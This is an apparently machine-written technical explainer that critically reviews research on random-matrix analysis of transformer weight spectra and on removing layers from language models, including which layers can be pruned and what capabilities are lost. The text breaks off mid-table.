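$A$ turns the row vector $(1,1)$ into $(4,4)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(2,-2)$, so its singular values are 4 and 2. $B$ turns $(1,-3)$ into zero, and its singular values are $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ and 0. Both matrices have an energy of 20, but all of $B$'s energy lies in one direction.

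### What a random matrix would look like

Let $W$ have $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m\le n$, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes its singular values when the matrix is large. They lie between two edges,

$$s_\pm=\sigma\left(\sqrt n\pm\sqrt m\right),$$

and their density between those edges is

$$P(s)=\frac{n/m}{\pi\, n\sigma^2\, s}\sqrt{(s_+^2-s^2)(s^2-s_-^2)}.$$

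The singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix run from 0 to $128\sigma$. Those of a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix run from $32\sigma$ to $96\sigma$, so the smallest is a third of the largest.

A spectral outlier is a singular value above the upper edge. If training adds one direction of strength $x\sigma\sqrt n$ to a square random matrix, and $x$ is greater than 1, the matrix gains a singular value near $(x+1/x)\sigma\sqrt n$, as a simulation in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) illustrates. With $x=2.5$, the value is $2.9\sigma\sqrt n$, well above the edge at $2\sigma\sqrt n$. If $x$ is below 1, the new direction produces no outlier. Outliers are therefore evidence of structure, but counting them can miss weaker learned directions.

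In 2023, researchers plotted histograms of the weights in GPT-2 models and found that nearly every weight matrix had an almost Gaussian distribution. The matrices can still have structure, because a histogram ignores where each entry sits. For example, adding one direction with $x=10$, spread evenly over all rows and columns, to a random matrix with $n=4{,}096$ changes each entry by only $0.16\sigma$ and raises the variance by 2.4%, which is too little to see in a histogram. But the matrix now has a singular value five times the edge. The singular values of GPT-2's matrices fell off roughly as a power law, unlike those of a Gaussian random matrix.

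Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, use the predictions of random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis" and treat departures from them as a sign that a network has learned something. In the image classifiers they studied, most singular values still followed these predictions after training. The spacings between neighbouring values matched those of a random matrix, and the entries of most singular vectors looked like Gaussian noise. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly departed from the predictions.

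They also explain why a matrix that looks random may still have been learned. Suppose a network learns to imitate a second network that has random weights. If it ends up with the same weights, its matrices will look random although everything in them was learned.

In a GPT-2-sized training run with a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay of 0.1 and 90,000 steps, decay at a constant learning rate would shrink the initial weights to about 7% of their original size. Most of the final weights must therefore have come from gradient updates rather than from initialization, even where they look random.

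### A count of outliers in eleven models

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to the query, key, value and output matrices of 11 models, including BERT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each matrix contains all the heads of a layer. The paper flags singular values above the law's estimated upper edge and computes their share of the energy.

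In LLaMA-2-7B, which uses ordinary multi-head attention, the researchers flagged an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in a query matrix as signal, and 1,392 in a value matrix. In LLaMA-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, they flagged 1,535 in a query matrix but only 219 in a value matrix. They concluded that query matrices have the most learned structure and that grouped-query attention leaves value matrices with a much less clear separation between signal and noise.

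The count depends on the noise estimate. With $\gamma$ as the ratio of the longer side to the shorter one, Dewage and colleagues set

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{\mathrm{median}(s_i^2)}{1+\gamma}$$

and describe their threshold as the standard Marchenko–Pastur one. For this definition of $\hat\sigma^2$, the standard edge is

$$\lambda_+=\hat\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt\gamma\right)^2,$$

and a singular value counts as an outlier if its square exceeds $\lambda_+$. The paper has no random control for these counts, but one can calculate what the method would flag in a matrix of pure noise.

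For a square random matrix, the median squared singular value is $0.6528\,n\sigma^2$, a constant that *ScreeNOT* (2020) uses for the same purpose. Here $\gamma=1$, so $\hat\sigma^2=0.326\,n\sigma^2$ and $\lambda_+=1.306\,n\sigma^2$. The true edge is at $4n\sigma^2$, about three times as high. In units of $\sigma\sqrt n$, the method flags everything above $\sqrt{1.306}=1.143$, while random singular values extend to 2. The share of random singular values above the threshold is

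$$\frac1\pi\int_{1.143}^{2}\sqrt{4-t^2}\,dt\approx0.314,$$

or 1,288 out of 4,096. Including a factor of $t^2$ in the integral gives their share of the energy, which is 72%.

For a 1,024 by 4,096 random matrix, the median is $0.916\,n\sigma^2$ and $\gamma=4$, so $\lambda_+=1.65\,n\sigma^2$. This threshold is again below the true edge of $2.25\,n\sigma^2$, but by much less, and the method flags 138 of the 1,024 values, which hold 25% of the energy. The table compares the reported averages with the results of this calculation for each matrix shape.

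| Matrix | Size | Flagged, reported | Flagged if random | Energy, reported | Energy if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,288 | 87.8% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,288 | 79.0% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | 1,288 | 90.1% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 138 | 75.4% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 138 | 43.1% | 25% |
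| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1,536 | 27 | 26 | 18.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 15.6% | 15% |

Most of the "outliers" in the square matrices are therefore values that the method would also flag in noise. Dewage and colleagues say that their noise estimate is approximate and differs only "slightly" from the exact one, but for a square matrix it is too low by a factor of three. Gavish and Donoho's rule for unknown noise levels keeps a direction of a square matrix only if its singular value exceeds 2.858 times the median. The threshold of Dewage and colleagues is only 1.414 times the median.

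### What survives the correction

The number of flagged values fell more than sixfold from LLaMA-2-7B's value matrices to LLaMA-3-8B's. The change in matrix shape can account for the whole decline, because the number would fall more than ninefold between random matrices of the same two shapes. LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices have 59% more flagged values than random matrices of the same shape, while LLaMA-2-7B's have 8% more. If anything, this suggests more structure under grouped-query attention, though the two models also differ in other ways.

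Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are more reliable. LLaMA-3-8B's key and value matrices are both 1,024 by 4,096, yet the key matrix has 341 flagged values and the value matrix has 219. LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices are also more uneven than its value matrices. So Dewage and colleagues are probably right that training concentrates queries and keys into fewer directions than values, even though the counts don't measure true outliers.

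Shape can also bias other spectral measures. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate how well a layer has been trained from how heavy the upper tail of its spectrum is. The spectrum of a random matrix becomes more concentrated as the matrix becomes less square, so these methods can rate a well-trained narrow layer as poorly trained. To correct this, the paper cuts every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same aspect ratio, pools the blocks' squared singular values and measures the tail of the pooled set. Using this measure to decide how much to prune from each layer of LLaMA-13B gave a perplexity of 414 instead of 2,029 after 70% of the weights were removed. The pruned model was still unusable, but the correction clearly changed which layers the method pruned least.

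A simple check is to apply the same threshold to a randomised copy of each matrix. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) makes this comparison, and normally no large outliers remain in the copy. For matrices that contain many heads, it would be best to shuffle entries only within each head, because if some heads have larger weights than others, the combined matrix's spectrum can exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge even when every head is pure noise.

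The paper also counts individual entries more than four standard deviations from zero. Its table of these entries appears to repeat the spectral counts, since the total for LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices is 49,133, an average of 1,535 for each of the 32 layers. In the ablation experiments, the number of large query entries is 883,337. A Gaussian distribution would produce about 34,000 among the 537 million entries in these matrices, so the tails are much heavier than Gaussian.

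### Channels that stand out in layer after layer

The evidence is much stronger for the persistent channels that Dewage and colleagues report. In each layer, they measured the norm of the row or column that connects a matrix to each channel of the residual stream. They flagged a channel if this norm was more than four standard deviations above the average, and called it persistent if it was flagged in at least three layers for the same kind of matrix.

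In a random model of LLaMA-2-7B's size, the chance of finding at least one persistent channel in a given type of matrix would be about one in a million. LLaMA-2-7B has 33 in its query matrices, 52 in its key matrices, 17 in its output matrices and one in its value matrices. Channel 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and channel 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32.

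In LLaMA2-7B, channel 2533 is one of the two channels that carry massive activations, and the super weight in the model's second layer writes to it. The most persistent channels in BERT-base are 381 and 308, whose LayerNorm parameters Kovaleva and colleagues found to be critical. The same channels therefore stand out in independent measurements of weights and activations.

A large norm does not establish what a channel does, however. Queries and keys read the residual stream after RMSNorm has multiplied each channel by a learned factor. If that factor is small for some channel, the query and key weights may be large only to compensate. Multiplying the factors into the matrices before measuring the norms would test this. In Llama, the output matrices write directly to the stream, so this effect can't explain their persistent channels.

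### Zeroing the outliers, and zeroing the rest

Dewage and colleagues also tested whether models need the flagged directions by zeroing all 112,458 flagged singular values in Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell close to chance on three benchmarks, from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings), from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, and from 82.3% to 50.8% on PIQA.

The flagged singular values held 87.5% of the energy in the query matrices, 84.6% in the output matrices, 74.7% in the key matrices and 43.6% in the value matrices. Removing that much of the attention weights would probably break a model, however the removed part was chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the largest singular values matter together, but not that the threshold separates signal from noise.

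For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen values below the threshold, but in other models. Zeroing 186,273 such values in LLaMA-2-7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 76.0% to 71.0%. However, the energy removed was not matched. Based on the reported shares, zeroing these values removed only about 7% of the energy in the query matrices and 11% in the value matrices. A fair comparison would remove equal energy from the same model.

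Even so, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about three fifths of its margin above chance. Dewage and colleagues accept that the directions below the threshold contain learned structure that matters for knowledge questions.

Zeroing the 7,013 values below the threshold in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, about 219 per layer, lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4% on MMLU, from 82.1% to 64.9% on HellaSwag, and from 81.2% to 77.9% on PIQA. Zeroing 98,866 unusually large individual entries in the same matrices instead lowered MMLU accuracy by only 4.8 points.

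The removed values were below the threshold but not small. In a value matrix, the 219 flagged values hold 43.1% of the energy and the other 805 hold 56.9%, so an average flagged direction has only 2.8 times the energy of an average unflagged one, compared with about 15 times in the model's query matrices. Zeroing 219 unflagged directions therefore removed about 15% of the energy of each value matrix and a fifth of the directions along which its heads can copy information.

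The fall to chance level on MMLU may overstate the loss of knowledge. MMLU usually requires the model to pick the letter of an answer, while PIQA compares the probabilities of full answers. A model that could no longer match letters to answers would score 25% on MMLU regardless of its other knowledge, and the tested model scored between 24.6% and 26.5% in all four subject groups. The experiment also used only one random choice of directions, so another choice might do less damage.

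### Structure at both ends of the spectrum

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) provide better evidence about small singular values in *Small Singular Values Matter*, a study of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated the noise in each matrix from the variance of all its entries and found far fewer outliers. A query matrix in Llama's tenth layer had only "a small number" of them, and Pythia's tenth-layer output matrix had none.

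Their estimate errs in the opposite direction because learned directions add to the variance, which raises the edge and can hide weaker outliers. By contrast, a surplus of very small values lowers the median, so the method of Dewage and colleagues flags more values as outliers. The number of outliers in a query matrix can therefore range from a handful to over a thousand depending on the estimate, and neither count measures how much of the matrix is learned.

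More surprisingly, some matrices also had singular values below the lower edge. These appeared in Llama's key and value matrices and in several feed-forward matrices, none of which are square. A square random matrix already has singular values close to zero, so a small one does not stand out. In a non-square matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, so training can make a direction stand out by shrinking its singular value.

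To test whether such directions carry information, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's input directions with the main directions of variation in the activations it receives. In the up-projection of BERT's tenth layer, the best match exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. The best match among 768 random directions would be about 0.11. The activations therefore vary along the directions with extreme singular values.

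They then zeroed one tenth of the singular values at a time in every Pythia matrix of a given kind. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity greatly. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths, so pruning these matrices from the smallest singular value up would remove some important directions before less important ones.

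Fine-tuning made the smallest singular values matter more. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes/no questions left accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed it after fine-tuning instead. According to the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

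Staats and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning stores information in small singular values, and warn that removing them could undo a model's alignment training. But fine-tuning after the removal can also repair the damage, as it did when BERT lost its outlier channels before fine-tuning. Comparing removal before and after fine-tuning therefore does not distinguish between these explanations. The comparison with the other tenths is stronger evidence, because those were also removed after fine-tuning and most did less harm. The warning about alignment remains untested, since the task was answering questions.

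### What other spectra add

The right baseline also depends on which matrix one studies. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a research blog post, examines the QK matrix of each head in GPT-2. Because a QK matrix is a product, even a random one has larger extreme values than the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, so the post simulates random products of the right size. It measures how many directions contribute with the participation ratio,

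$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4},$$

which is 64 if all 64 directions of a GPT-2 head are equally strong and 1 if a single direction dominates. Most GPT-2 heads were close to the random baseline, with the clearest exceptions in early layers. Larger models had lower ratios relative to head size, so their heads depend on fewer directions.

Findings differ on how structure varies with depth. Dewage and colleagues found that the share of energy above their threshold declines from early to late layers. Staats and colleagues found more large singular values in layer 20 of Pythia than in layer 2. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) compared eleven GPT-2-style models in several languages and found that the spectra became more concentrated in the last few layers, especially in the matrices that write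 to the residual stream. The models and measures all differ, so there may be no general trend.

Garbers and Oh also tested whether the singular values are useful on their own. They initialized new models with weights whose size and singular values followed the pattern of trained models, but whose directions were random. After training, validation perplexity was 22.24, compared with 21.68 for ordinary random weights. This suggests that the singular values alone carry little of what the trained models had learned. However, a model initialized with another model's trained weights also scored 21.68, so this test could not detect much benefit from the directions either. Each method had only one run.

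The theory of why outliers arise is still at an early stage. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* describes their origin in trained attention layers as poorly understood. It derives the exact spectrum of a trained attention layer, but only for one simplified head and synthetic data.

### Is a direction with a small singular value dispensable?

The cost of deleting a direction depends on the input as well as on the singular value. If one sets $s_k$ to zero, the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes by $s_k(x\cdot u_k)v_k$, and the average squared change is

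$$s_k^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u_k)^2\big].$$

Suppose one direction has a singular value of 3 and a typical input size of 0.5, and another has a singular value of 0.5 and a typical input size of 10. Deleting the first causes an average squared change in the output of $3^2\times0.5^2=2.25$. Deleting the second causes one of $0.5^2\times10^2=25$, about eleven times as large, even though its singular value is smaller. Training may well produce such cases, because shrinking the response to a very strong input keeps the output within a useful range.

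This formula explains why the overlap with the activations matters in the results of Staats and colleagues. But it measures only the change in one matrix's output, which later blocks may suppress or amplify. A direction with a small singular value is a reasonable candidate for removal only if the inputs along it are also small, and a test on the whole model has to confirm that it can be removed.

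Even an entirely random matrix can be essential to a network. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same architecture, but froze the first two layers of one at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. When they removed singular values from the first two layers of each until 80% of the total was gone, the fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the output of the random ones.

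## Why can whole layers be removed, and what is lost?

Researchers remove a layer by deleting its attention and feed-forward blocks and passing the residual stream straight to the next layer. Two 2024 papers showed that models can lose many layers this way and still answer multiple-choice questions well. Both papers removed the layers that changed the residual stream least.

### Two similarity scores

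In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues introduced block influence. Despite its name, it scores a whole layer. If $h_\ell$ is a token's vector in the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right],$$

where the average covers all tokens in a set of sample texts. A score of zero means that the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B lowered its accuracy on MMLU only from 55.0% to 52.2%.

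Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a run of $n$ consecutive layers at once. They chose the run with the smallest angular distance between the stream before it and the stream after it:

$$d(h_\ell,h_{\ell+n})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right).$$

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" measured the angular distance between the vectors entering and leaving each run of consecutive layers, at the last token of each text. Vectors pointing in the same direction have a distance of 0, and perpendicular ones have a distance of 0.5. The runs with the smallest distance were the best candidates for removal, and they usually lay in the deeper part of the network. With a little fine-tuning to repair the damage, some models could lose up to half of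 their layers before their accuracy on question answering collapsed.

### Why neighbouring states look alike

Similarity between neighbouring states follows largely from the way the stream adds up. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1, and that each is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so no layer repeats another. After $\ell$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$, and its cosine similarity with the stream $n$ layers later is

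$$\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+n})=\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell}\,\sqrt{\ell+n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+n}}.$$

The second layer then has a block influence of 0.29 and the thirty-second 0.016, though both contribute equally. For a run of eight layers, the angular distance is 0.30 if the run starts after layer 4 and 0.17 if it starts after layer 24. Both scores therefore make deep layers look more removable even when depth makes no difference to what a layer adds. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, but the bias remains whenever the stream grows faster than the updates do.

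The sum also explains why deleting a layer doesn't immediately break the model. Without the thirty-second layer in this example, the next layer receives an input about 10 degrees from the usual one, close enough for it to work much as before. But the model loses everything the deleted layer contributed.

### How much of the similarity comes from training?

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise the similarity between all of a model's layers in one number. Their formula for this number, the effective depth, groups pairs of layers by how far apart they are. For a model with $L$ layers, it simplifies to

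$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}},\qquad \overline{\mathrm{CKA}}=\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell,H_m).$$

Effective depth is the reciprocal of the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, which has a CKA of 1. It equals 1 if all layers have the same representation and $L$, the number of layers, if every two different layers have a CKA of 0.

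If the layers' updates are equally large and unrelated, the CKA between an earlier layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$ is $\ell/m$. The average is then $(L+1)/2L$, and the effective depth is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This effective depth is less than 2 for any number of layers. A 32-layer model in which every layer adds something new would have an effective depth of 1.94, so a low value is not evidence that layers are unused.

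Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 web passages, averaging the residual stream over each passage's tokens. In 15 models, effective depth was 20% to 44% below this reference value. Correlation between the layers' updates explains most of the gap. When the calculation accounted for the updates' actual sizes, all 16 models were still below the reference, but when it also accounted for the similarity between updates, all 16 were above it.

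They also measured models with random weights. Effective depth divided by $L$ differed by at most 0.018 between trained and random versions, and Gahtan and colleagues conclude that architecture and initialization largely set its scale. However, dividing by $L$ makes the differences look small. In a 24-layer model, the whole range from 1 to 2 shrinks to the range from 0.042 to 0.083. Converting their figures back to average similarity gives a different impression:

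| Model | Layers | Average similarity, trained | Average similarity, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Unrelated updates would give about 0.52 or less in all five. Much of the similarity was therefore present before training. Training then increased it substantially in the smaller Qwen models, changed it little in OLMo-2-7B, and apparently reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B.

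The result for Llama may be due to massive activations. The norm of Llama's first token is up to 310 times that of other tokens, so this token can dominate the average over a passage. When Gahtan and colleagues used only the second token of each passage, the gap to the reference grew from 24% to 41%. That corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.87, which is close to the value for random weights. However, they measured the random model with the first token included.

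The gap also shows no common trend across training checkpoints. In OLMo-2-13B it stayed between 40% and 43% from initialization to 5 trillion training tokens. In Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion, so the layers became more distinct.

### Are deep layers the most removable?

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed one layer at a time from two 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, and measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The first few layers were critical, and removing one could raise perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, the damage grew with depth, so the shallower ones were more redundant, which is the opposite of what similarity scores suggest.

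This conflicts less with the 2024 results than it seems to. A similarity score measures how far a layer rotates the residual stream, not how much that rotation changes the prediction. A late layer may rotate the stream by only a few degrees and still determine whether "cold" or "the" is the top prediction. Removing an early layer also leaves more later layers that may partly compensate for the loss than removing a late one does.

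Gromov and colleagues tested their choices by deleting long runs of layers, fine-tuning the model and scoring it on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice accuracy can partly survive damage that ruins perplexity, as it did in OLMo-7B without its super weights, and fine-tuning can repair some of that damage. Deep layers could therefore matter a great deal to the original model's predictions and still be the easiest to do without once the model has been fine-tuned. Settling this would require removing the same layers from the same model and measuring both perplexity and accuracy, before and after fine-tuning.

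Single-layer results from Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, fit neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. In Qwen3-8B, with layers numbered from 0 to 35, perplexity on WikiText-2 changed as follows:

| Layer removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% |
| 6 | 73.9% |
| 7 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 32 | 11.2% |

Of these removals, the one that raises perplexity least is in the middle of the model. Layer 6 is the seventh layer, and in the related Qwen3 14B the seventh layer injects the massive activations. If Qwen3-8B does the same, removing layer 6 would disrupt its attention sinks, which could explain why that removal raises perplexity nearly eight times as much as removing the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either layer 11 or layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%. In the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, removing layer 3, 5, 13 or 15 alone raised it by between 5.1% and 6.5%.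 Removing even an early layer can therefore do little damage, and the position where removal does the least damage depends on the model.

The damage from removing layers also depends on the model's design. Chen and Wei trained a pre-norm model and one with their own design, Keel, on the same 250 billion tokens. Keel multiplies the residual stream by a constant before adding each block's output, then normalises the sum. Removing shallow layers did more damage in Keel than in the pre-norm model, so Keel makes fuller use of them. Chen and Wei also argue that pre-norm weakens the contribution of deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing deep layers does more damage than removing shallow ones.

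Garcia's version of block influence selected early layers of Llama-3.1-8B for removal rather than deep ones, and removing the five it selected, layers 2 to 6, raised perplexity by 765%. But Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compared the same model's layers token by token and found that its early layers are distinct and its later ones more alike. Garcia's result may therefore reflect how he computed the score, which makes it weak evidence against block influence as Men and colleagues defined it.

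### The choice of layers depends on the criterion

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested whether redundancy is a fixed property of a model. They removed seven or nine layers from each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using two criteria for choosing the layers: keeping perplexity on C4 low, and preserving the model's preference for correct answers on a set of commonsense questions. For each criterion they ran seven search methods, from scoring every layer once to evolutionary search.

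The perplexity criterion mostly selected neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while the question criterion selected more widely spread layers. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B with nine layers removed. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of text, and accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, on which guessing would score 37.5%.

| Search method | Perplexity criterion: perplexity | Accuracy | Question criterion: perplexity | Accuracy |
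|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each layer once | 32.4 | 54.7% | 54,071 | 53.3% |
| Remove the cheapest layer, rescore, repeat | 27.6 | 54.4% | 967 | 60.1% |
| Bayesian optimization | 27.6 | 56.4% | 61.3 | 60.6% |

The intact model has a perplexity of 15.6 and an accuracy of 74.1%. In the first row, two pruned models differ by a factor of more than 1,600 in perplexity but by only 1.4 points in accuracy. One of them can hardly predict text, but a multiple-choice test would not show this.

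The experiment changed the measure and the text together, so the difference could come from either. Kim and colleagues also used only 64 calibration texts and one random seed. Their subtitle states that calibration matters more than search. That holds for perplexity, but the choice of criterion changed accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while the choice of search method changed it by up to 7.5.

### Replacing a layer and swapping two layers

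Garcia compared two tests of whether a pair of layers is redundant. The replacement test overwrites one layer's weights with the other's, so the model runs the same layer twice. The interchange test swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. Each test measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, as a KL divergence in nats. The replacement test is run in both directions, and the larger divergence is used.

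The replacement test measures whether one layer can substitute for another, and the interchange test measures whether their order matters. Garcia argues that if the order hardly matters, each layer's contribution depends little on the other's, so removing the weaker layer loses only its own contribution. That contribution may still be large, and Garcia treats the link between interchangeability and safe removal as empirical.

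In Qwen3-8B, the most similar pair had a distance of 0.171 under replacement and 0.056 under interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding distances were 0.005 and 0.001. Garcia then used each test to choose three layers to remove. The table shows the rise in perplexity on a short sample of WikiText-2.

| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange test | 10.2% | 40.3% |
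| Replacement test | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| At random (one set) | 17.2% | 40.4% |
| Remove the cheapest layer, rescore, repeat | 11.2% | 28.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the three layers selected by the replacement test did nearly five times as much damage as removing the three selected by the interchange test. That comparison uses the better of two interchange variants, which took all three layers from one region. Removing the layers selected by the other variant, which spread them out, caused 15.3% damage, barely less than removing the random set. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the layers selected by either test did no better than removing the random set. The choice of test can thus matter a great deal in one model and not at all in another. Measuring the effect of removal directly worked about as well or better in both models.

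Garcia found that layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium are the model's most similar pair under replacement. Removing layer 5 raises perplexity by 5.1%, but merging the two layers by averaging their weights raises it by 677%. Two layers can evidently do similar work with incompatible weights. Wietrzykowski's test on SmolLM2 replaced a layer with the average of its neighbours, so it may have greatly overstated how much the model depends on some of its layers.

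Training makes layers harder to substitute for one another. In Pythia-1.4B, averaged over neighbouring pairs, replacement moved the output 0.034 nats further than interchange before training and 0.403 nats further by the end. A minority of pairs with very large differences raised the final average, so the typical pair changed less than these figures suggest.

### What pruned models can no longer do

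In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers that the intact model had written. The table gives the share of the original score that remained when they chose which layers to remove by block influence and took the prompts from Dolci, a general instruction dataset. The classification average covers seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and the generation average covers mathematics, two coding tests and summarization.

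| Model | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that guessed every answer would keep about half of Llama's average classification score but none of its mathematics score. The pruned Llama kept about 84% of its classification margin above guessing. That is still well above 63.4%, so pruning did harm generation more than classification.

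Errors that build up over a long answer could account for the rest. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and scored only the first token of the answer, a single digit. Guessing would score 10%. Pruning lowered average accuracy to 29%, and fine-tuning restored only part of the loss. Llama recovered to about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Since the models had to produce only one token, pruning had damaged their arithmetic itself as well as their long answers.

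The errors in longer answers fit this. One pruned model set up a word problem about egg production correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. In code, pruned models left parentheses unbalanced and used undefined variables. Removing layer 23 alone from Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of mismatched parentheses. Summarization was much less sensitive to losing a single layer, except where the removal made the text generally repetitive. Repetition can't explain most of the failures in mathematics and code, because the text remained fluent near several of the sharpest drops in accuracy.

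Shrestha and colleagues also tried to repair three pruned models under more favourable conditions. They fine-tuned all the weights on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested the models on new problems from the same set. Llama solved 51.5% of them, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen solved 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral solved 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

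At least two of the models could have recovered more than they did with the specialised training. In the main experiment, Llama had lost the same number of layers, and fine-tuning on general instructions brought it to 60.1% on the same test while using less compute. Mistral also did better with the general data, at about 18%.

Much longer training does not necessarily restore arithmetic either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Pruning cut accuracy on the one-digit sums from 58% to 13%, and the later training did not restore the lost accuracy. The model's developers reported better results on other tests after further training on mathematics and code, so the loss may not be permanent.

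Removing fewer layers does less damage. The models that Shrestha and colleagues tested kept roughly 85% to 90% of their original performance after losing two layers.

### The opposite pattern in a diffusion model

A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text by doing so over many steps, instead of predicting one token after another. LLaDA-8B is one such model, with almost the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B. Conzelmann and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B's early layers are the most alike, with nearly identical states across 15 or more layers.

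Channel 3848 causes much of this similarity because its values are very large at every position through the first half of the network and dominate the cosine similarity. But even when Conzelmann and colleagues left the channel out of the similarity calculation, LLaDA's layers were more alike than Llama's. Setting the channel to zero in the model reduced accuracy on a small set of word problems from 83% to 0%.

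The difference also affects pruning. Conzelmann and colleagues deleted half of each model's weights, with the share ranging from 42% at one end of the network to 58% at the other. LLaDA scored 8.4% higher when the early layers lost more, and Llama scored 8.4% lower. They deleted individual weights throughout the model, so the result does not show that LLaDA could lose its early layers entirely.

Dream-7B is a diffusion model fine-tuned from the trained weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. Its layers have almost the same pattern of similarity as Qwen's, so the earlier training largely determines which layers look alike, and filling in masked tokens does not by itself produce LLaDA's pattern.

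Conzelmann and colleagues then trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the training objective. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group of four layers.

| Training objective | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
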